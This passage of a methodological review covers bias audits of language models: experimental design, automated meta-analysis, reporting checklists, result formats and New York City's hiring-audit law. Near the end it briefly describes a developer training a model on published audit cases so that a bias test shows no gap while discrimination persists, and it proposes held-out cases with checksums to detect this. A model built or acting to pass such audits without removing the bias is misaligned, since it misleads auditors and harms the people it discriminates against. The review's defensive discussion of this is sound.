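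The models tended to favour left-wing and centrist politicians over right-wing ones, and Western countries over the Global South. These patterns kept the same direction in English, Russian and Chinese and under all four prompts, but the task mattered more than the language or prompt. Israel scored above average on three tasks (+0.15) but far below average when models judged breaches of international law (−0.43). The same models produced both results, which might have appeared contradictory if separate papers had each studied a different task.

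The audit's scores are less informative about the size of a bias. For each sentence, the team subtracts the average answer across all names from each name's answer and divides by the standard deviation. A model whose answers barely change with the name can therefore score as high as one whose answers change a lot, if it favours the same names each time. The average absolute score was 0.20 in English and about 0.09 in the other two languages, but this does not show that names changed English answers twice as much.

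A crossed experiment also cannot include retired models such as the 2023 versions of GPT-3.5, so old papers are the only evidence of how those versions treated people. Elbouanani and colleagues left out GPT and Gemini models because testing them at this scale would have been too expensive and hard to reproduce. Their results therefore cover only open-weight models, although many people use closed ones.

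A single team's results also depend on its own choices, however many answers it collects. GPT-5.1 wrote the sentences, suggested the tasks and drew up the list of companies. The team compared the results with those from real texts, and for one version of Llama 3 the correlations between the two sets of bias scores were between 0.88 and 0.98. But the team also warns that small changes in wording can shift the scores. The four prompts varied only the labels and whether the model saw examples, so they would not reveal a quirk that the sentences shared.

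Readers also have to trust that the team reported everything. Vosgerau, Simonsohn and colleagues (2019) show in *99% Impossible* that when a paper pools several of its authors' own studies, the pooled result is valid only if the authors did not select any studies or analyses based on their findings. An auditor who tried five crossed experiments and published one would have the same problem. A second team could expose it by running its own version of the experiment.

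Several teams could instead agree on the outcome, the formats and the list of AI models, but each write their own cases, names and prompts. Research on human hiring has already shared a design across countries. *Hiring Discrimination in the Organisational Context* presents data from the same experiment in Germany, Norway, Poland and Romania, in which 2,506 recruiters made 15,036 evaluations of hypothetical candidates. With enough teams, a multilevel analysis of a shared AI audit could estimate how much the results depend on which team ran it. For models that are still available, such an audit would provide better evidence than a meta-analysis of old papers.

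### Can software keep a review up to date?

New models appear so often that a review may be outdated by the time it is published. Researchers in other fields sometimes keep "living" reviews, which they update as new studies appear. AI systems could do some of the updating.

In *AUTOSYNTHESIS*, Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues (2026) built a system that takes a research question, searches for studies, extracts their statistics and calculates a pooled effect. Language models read the papers, and ordinary code does the statistical calculations. The team tested the system on whether language models are more persuasive than humans, a question Hölbling and colleagues had already answered. Two researchers worked on both projects.

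The system included eight studies, five of which were among the seven in the human review. It found 71.4% of the human reviewers' studies, and 62.5% of its own selections matched theirs. One of the two studies it missed had no accessible full text. Two of its three extra studies were relevant but had appeared too late for the human review or in a source it did not search. The third measured whether people preferred AI messages, not whether the messages persuaded them. After allowing for the inaccessible study and the two relevant extra ones, the team put the two figures at 85.7% and 87.5%.

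The pooled results differed more than these percentages suggest:

| | Human review | AutoSynthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage of AI, in standard deviations | 0.020 | 0.143 |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.048 to +0.093 | +0.059 to +0.226 |
| I-squared | 76% | 88% |

Taherinezhad and colleagues describe the conclusions as broadly similar because the estimates differ by less than 0.20. By that standard, any estimate from −0.18 to +0.22 would have agreed with the human estimate. But a reader would see a clear disagreement, since one review found no significant difference and the other found that AI was more persuasive (p < 0.001). Neither confidence interval contains the other review's estimate. Hölbling and colleagues' result also stayed non-significant whichever single study they left out.

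Part of the difference may come from which comparisons each review allowed. The human reviewers compared AI only with humans, while the system's instructions also allowed other controls that did not use a language model. Differences in data extraction may also have contributed. For the seven effect sizes that the team could match, the correlation between the two reviews was 0.69, which was not statistically significant with so few pairs (p = 0.085).

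The team recommends using the system mainly to update good existing reviews, with experts still making the important judgements. For bias audits, the experts would need to check which group each new result favours, which model version the audit tested, and whether its data overlap with data from an audit already in the review.

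## What would an audit have to report for others to use it?

Neither a human reviewer nor an automated system can pool a result reported without enough detail. Suppose an abstract states only that "across 1,000 matched pairs of applications, the model showed significant racial bias (p < 0.01)". Each pair has one application from group A and an otherwise identical one from group B. All three audits in the table below fit that description. A positive gap means the model favoured group A.

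| Pairs where only A succeeds | Pairs where only B succeeds | Gap in points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | +1.0 | 0.3 |
| 130 | 80 | +5.0 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 300 | −20.0 | 1.9 |

A reader of the abstract can't tell which group the model favoured or whether the gap was 1 point or 20, so a reviewer could use the audit only in a vote count.

Suppose the abstract for the second audit also gave the gap of 5.0 points. A p-value of 0.01 means the gap is 2.58 standard errors from zero, so the standard error must be below 5.0/2.58 ≈ 1.9 points. But a reviewer who used 1.9 in a fixed-effect analysis would give the audit only a little over half the weight it should have. If the abstract gave the exact p-value, 0.0005, the reviewer could calculate the correct standard error, 5.0/3.48 ≈ 1.4 points.

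### What a table of paired decisions adds

The most useful thing the auditors could publish is the full table of decisions:

| | B accepted | B rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **A accepted** | 250 pairs | 130 pairs |
| **A rejected** | 80 pairs | 540 pairs |

From these four numbers, a reviewer can calculate:

- the acceptance rates, 38% for A and 33% for B, and the gap of 5.0 points;
- the standard error, √(0.21 − 0.05²) / √1,000 ≈ 1.4 points;
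- the ratio of B's acceptance rate to A's, 0.33/0.38 ≈ 0.87;
- the odds ratio for the groups as a whole, 1.24, and within pairs, 130/80 ≈ 1.6.

A reviewer who had only the acceptance rates and treated them as coming from separate samples would get a p-value of about 0.02 and might wrongly conclude that the abstract's claim was exaggerated.

For ratings, a reviewer needs each group's average and standard deviation (s), and the correlation (r) between the ratings of the two versions of each application. With n applications, the standard error of the gap is:

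√(s_A² + s_B² − 2 × r × s_A × s_B) / √n

If n is 100, both standard deviations are 1 point and the correlation is 0.9, the standard error of the mean difference is about 0.045 points. A reviewer who didn't know the correlation and assumed it was zero would get 0.14, about three times the correct value.

Refusals can change the result too. Suppose the model refused to assess 50 of the group B applications that the table counts as rejected. The gap is 5.0 points if the auditor counts refusals as rejections and 3.3 points if the auditor leaves those 50 applications out. It would be zero if the model had assessed and accepted all 50. Unless the auditor reports refusals for each group, nobody else can check how much they affect the gap.

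Even a complete table would be misleading if all 1,000 pairs came from ten cases, because repeated answers about one case are not independent. Auditors can solve this by publishing a spreadsheet with one row for each combination of case, model and prompt. Each row would hold the four counts and each group's number of refusals.

### A minimum list

| What to report | What others cannot do without it |
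|---|---|
| Exact model version, dates of the test, and access route (an app, a programming interface or a downloaded copy) | Match results for the same model across audits, or estimate a trend over time |
| Settings, such as temperature, seeds and reasoning mode | Tell whether a rerun differs because of the model or the settings |
| Full prompts, including those tried and rejected | Estimate how much the gap varies between prompts |
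| Cases and names | Check whether two audits share materials and are therefore not independent |
| Number of distinct cases, and calls per case | Calculate a clustered standard error |
| Paired counts, or averages with their spread and correlation, with the groups labelled | Calculate the gap, its direction and its standard error |
| Refusals and invalid answers for each group | Work out how far missing answers could move the gap |
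| Every comparison made | Correct for multiple comparisons |
| Raw answers and code | Apply common definitions to several audits, or find mistakes |

Young and Matthews report almost everything on the list in their audit of pain management. They give the patients' names, the wording of the prompts and the dates of the test, November 5 to 7, 2026. For each of the 24 configurations in their second study, they list the provider, the reasoning setting and the number of invalid answers. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, gave 46 invalid answers out of 3,120 with reasoning on. They also tested whether invalid answers were more common for some patient groups than others. But they did not vary the wording of the instructions, so a reviewer cannot estimate from their data how much the gaps depend on the wording.

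Raw answers are also the best protection against hidden mistakes. Vohra and Ravikiran could find the cause of their false 0.32-point penalty for Black applicants because they had the score for each application. They released their prompts, raw responses and code, so other researchers can check the correction.

### Checklists for medical studies

Medical researchers already have checklists that cover part of this list. Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*, set out 19 main items for healthcare studies, divided into 50 smaller ones. An audit of an existing model should report:

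- the model's name, version and last date of training;
- settings such as the seed and temperature;
- the date of the test, if the model is closed;
- how the researchers designed and selected their prompts;
- whether the data and code are available.

Researchers could satisfy the last item without sharing anything, by stating that the data are unavailable. No item explicitly requires the full text of the prompts, the number of calls per case, refusals by group or a list of every comparison. The items on study protocols and registration apply only when researchers evaluate a model as part of clinical work, which excludes most bias audits.

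A second checklist, CHART, covers studies of chatbots that give health advice or summarise medical evidence. *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies* (Huo, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes how 531 people, including clinicians, researchers and journal editors, rated the proposed items before a panel of 48 agreed on the final 12. The items cover which model was used, how the prompts were developed, when and where the queries were made, and access to data and code.

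CHART also covers sample size, which the panel said includes the number of independent responses. For a bias audit, the number of distinct cases matters more.

Neither checklist covers audits of hiring or lending. Both are voluntary unless a journal requires them for publication, as Gallifant and colleagues urge journals to do. A completed checklist can still leave gaps. In one published example, *Appendix A. CHART Checklist and Methodological Diagram*, the entry for the study protocol is "N/A".

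### Do researchers follow the checklists?

*Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* (Suh, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) examined 246 radiology studies published between November 30, 2022 and the end of 2024. All named the model, but most left out other basic details. The table compares studies published before and after TRIPOD-LLM first appeared online on July 25, 2024.

| Detail reported | Before (124 studies) | After (122 studies) |
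|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | 26.6% | 28.7% |
| Date of access | 37.1% | 34.4% |
| Full prompts | 51.6% | 30.3% |
| Number of attempts | 27.4% | 18.0% |
| Temperature or similar settings | 13.7% | 19.4% |

Of these changes, only the fall in full prompts was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The later studies appeared within about five months of the checklist, so much of the work on them was probably finished before it was available, and these results don't show that it failed.

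Smaller reviews have found similar gaps. *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* covers eight studies. None gave its prompts in full, and only one cited a reporting guideline for language models. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* applied TRIPOD-LLM to 23 studies of kidney medicine. It found that the studies often left out details of their prompts and seldom shared code.

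Experience with clinical trials suggests that reporting takes time to improve. *Large Language Model Analysis of Reporting Quality of Randomized Clinical Trial Articles* used a language model to check 21,041 trial reports against CONSORT, the standard reporting checklist for such trials. Reporting had improved steadily since CONSORT was introduced but was still incomplete.

### Shared formats for results

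A checklist lists what authors should report, but a reviewer still has to find each figure in the text. Shared data formats avoid this by storing the details in fields a computer can read. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, propose such a format for AI tests of all kinds and have used it to collect results for 22,235 models.

Details about how a test was run matter when comparing scores. For example, two sources that used different testing software reported scores of 63.7 and 48.8 for the same model, LLaMA 65B, on a widely used knowledge test. The collection keeps both scores, along with the information needed to explain the difference.

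For meta-analysis, the most useful part of the format is an optional file with the prompt, answer and score for each case. Batzner and colleagues reran some published tests and used such files to find that one model's official answers on a reasoning test were all blank and had scored zero. In the rerun, the model gave real answers and scored slightly above zero. The official average alone would have suggested that the model had answered incorrectly.

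Bias auditors would need to add some conventions of their own. The format records whether a lower score is better, but not which group a positive gap favours. For a gap that can favour either group, neither a higher nor a lower score is better.

The format also can't supply information that nobody recorded. The collection draws on 31 reporting formats, and on average only 23% of the results in each format include the temperature and only 27% include the platform that ran the model.

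Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, analysed about 102,000 results from the same collection. They found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and measure lacked at least one basic detail needed for a rerun, usually the temperature or the limit on answer length. For 180 pairs of model and test, both the model's developer and an outside group had reported results. The outside groups gave 16.6% of these basic details on average, and the developers gave none. When several organisations had reported the same measure for the same model, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases.

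Most of these results come from general tests of ability rather than bias audits, but they still show that a good format is of little use if the people running the tests leave most of it blank.

### Mandatory audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, bars employers and employment agencies from using certain automated hiring and promotion tools unless the tools have had a bias audit in the past year. Employers and agencies must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates or employees.

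The audits usually compare real applicants instead of matched pairs, so a gap could come from differences in qualifications as well as from the tool. They are therefore unsuitable for pooling with correspondence audits, but they are a good test of mandatory reporting.

If a tool selects applicants, the audit must give the selection rate for each sex and racial group, and for combinations of the two. If it scores them, the audit must give the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. The audit must also give an impact ratio:

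impact ratio = group's rate / highest group's rate

If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the impact ratio for women is 0.40/0.50 = 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, tried to collect every audit published by early November 2024. They knew of no public register, so the search took hundreds of hours. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, and only about 2% of the 500 largest US companies had published one. The others did not necessarily break the law, because employers have wide latitude to decide whether it covers their tools. Some employers or auditors had replaced an old report with a new one at the same web address, and one report disappeared before the team could save a copy.

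The published figures do allow some comparisons. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, always for a racial group or a combination of race and sex, never for sex alone. But several problems limit what anyone can conclude from the ratios:

- **Different comparison groups.** In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest group's rate. Auditors had disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.
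- **Unknown versions.** Gerchick and colleagues found reports from both 2023 and 2024 for 13 combinations of employer, tool and auditor. Without version numbers, they could not tell whether a change in the results reflected a change in the tool.
- **Repeated results.** Some employers published what appeared to be the same results as other employers that used the same tool, so a meta-analysis could count them more than once.
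- **Invented data.** The law allows "test data" when there is too little real data. One audit used a random number generator to produce the applicants' scores, so its results revealed nothing about the tool.

An audit would also have to report the size of each group, which at least one published audit left out. If there are 100 applicants in each group, an impact ratio of 0.8 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.59 to 1.09, so the true rates could be equal. With 10,000 in each group, the interval runs from 0.78 to 0.83.

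The most common problem, found in 83% of the audits, was that some applicants had not stated their race or sex and auditors left them out of the ratios. Suppose that in the example above, another 50 applicants had not stated their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the selection rate for women would be 40/150, or about 27%. If the tool selected them all, the rate would be 90/150, or 60%. The women's rate could therefore be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2 times the men's.

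When Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits, they found that 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants probably don't all belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

They recommend that future laws require a central public register, permanent copies of old audits, and a standard format that includes the tool's version number. They also want auditors to calculate how far missing data could change the results. As of 2025, they knew of no case in which the city had enforced the law.

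### Objections to full disclosure

Full reporting takes time, which small teams may not have. Reuel and colleagues argue that checklists are burdensome and duplicate work, and that researchers have not widely used such documentation. But most audits run from a script that already contains the prompts, names and settings, and that script can also save each answer with the date. Batzner and colleagues provide software that converts the records of three common testing tools into their format, and they accept incomplete entries. A team with time for only one more step could publish the spreadsheet of counts for each case.

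Failing to share results also costs money. Batzner and colleagues conservatively estimate that rerunning the tests in their collection would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

Auditors cannot get some information. Young and Matthews could not find out the numerical precision at which companies ran GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they listed it as "not disclosed". TRIPOD-LLM allows such statements. If a company's terms of service restricted the publication of its model's answers, an auditor could publish the counts and let other researchers inspect the answers under a confidentiality agreement. The same arrangement would work for audits that use real people's job applications or medical records.

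Publishing test cases also risks putting them in the training data of later models. Young and Matthews wrote six cases that were still unpublished when they ran their tests, but their other 50 had been public since 2021. They point out that any earlier exposure would affect every version of a case equally, because the auditor adds the patient's identity afterwards. This is a good reply if a model has merely seen the cases, but if a developer trained a model to treat those particular patients equally, the audit could find no gap even though the model still discriminated in other cases.

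Auditors can reduce this risk by publishing half the cases immediately and the rest after a year or two. In the meantime, they could publish a checksum of the hidden cases, a short code calculated from the file that would change if anyone edited the cases. If a later model showed a gap on the hidden cases but not on the published ones, auditors would have reason to suspect it was trained on the published ones.

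Finally, a fixed standard can keep a poor measure in use. Local Law 144 requires auditors of scoring tools to use the median as the cutoff, but employers choose their own cutoffs. An employer that interviews only the top 5% of applicants learns little from the share of each group that scores in the top half. Gaebler and colleagues found that changing the cutoff can even change which group is ahead.

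The solution is to standardise the data that audits report instead of the measure of bias. If auditors published how many people in each group received each score, readers could calculate the gap between groups at any cutoff, and researchers who later developed a better measure could apply it to old audits. The standards can also change. Gallifant and colleagues plan to review TRIPOD-LLM every three months, and Batzner and colleagues can add fields to their format without rewriting old records.
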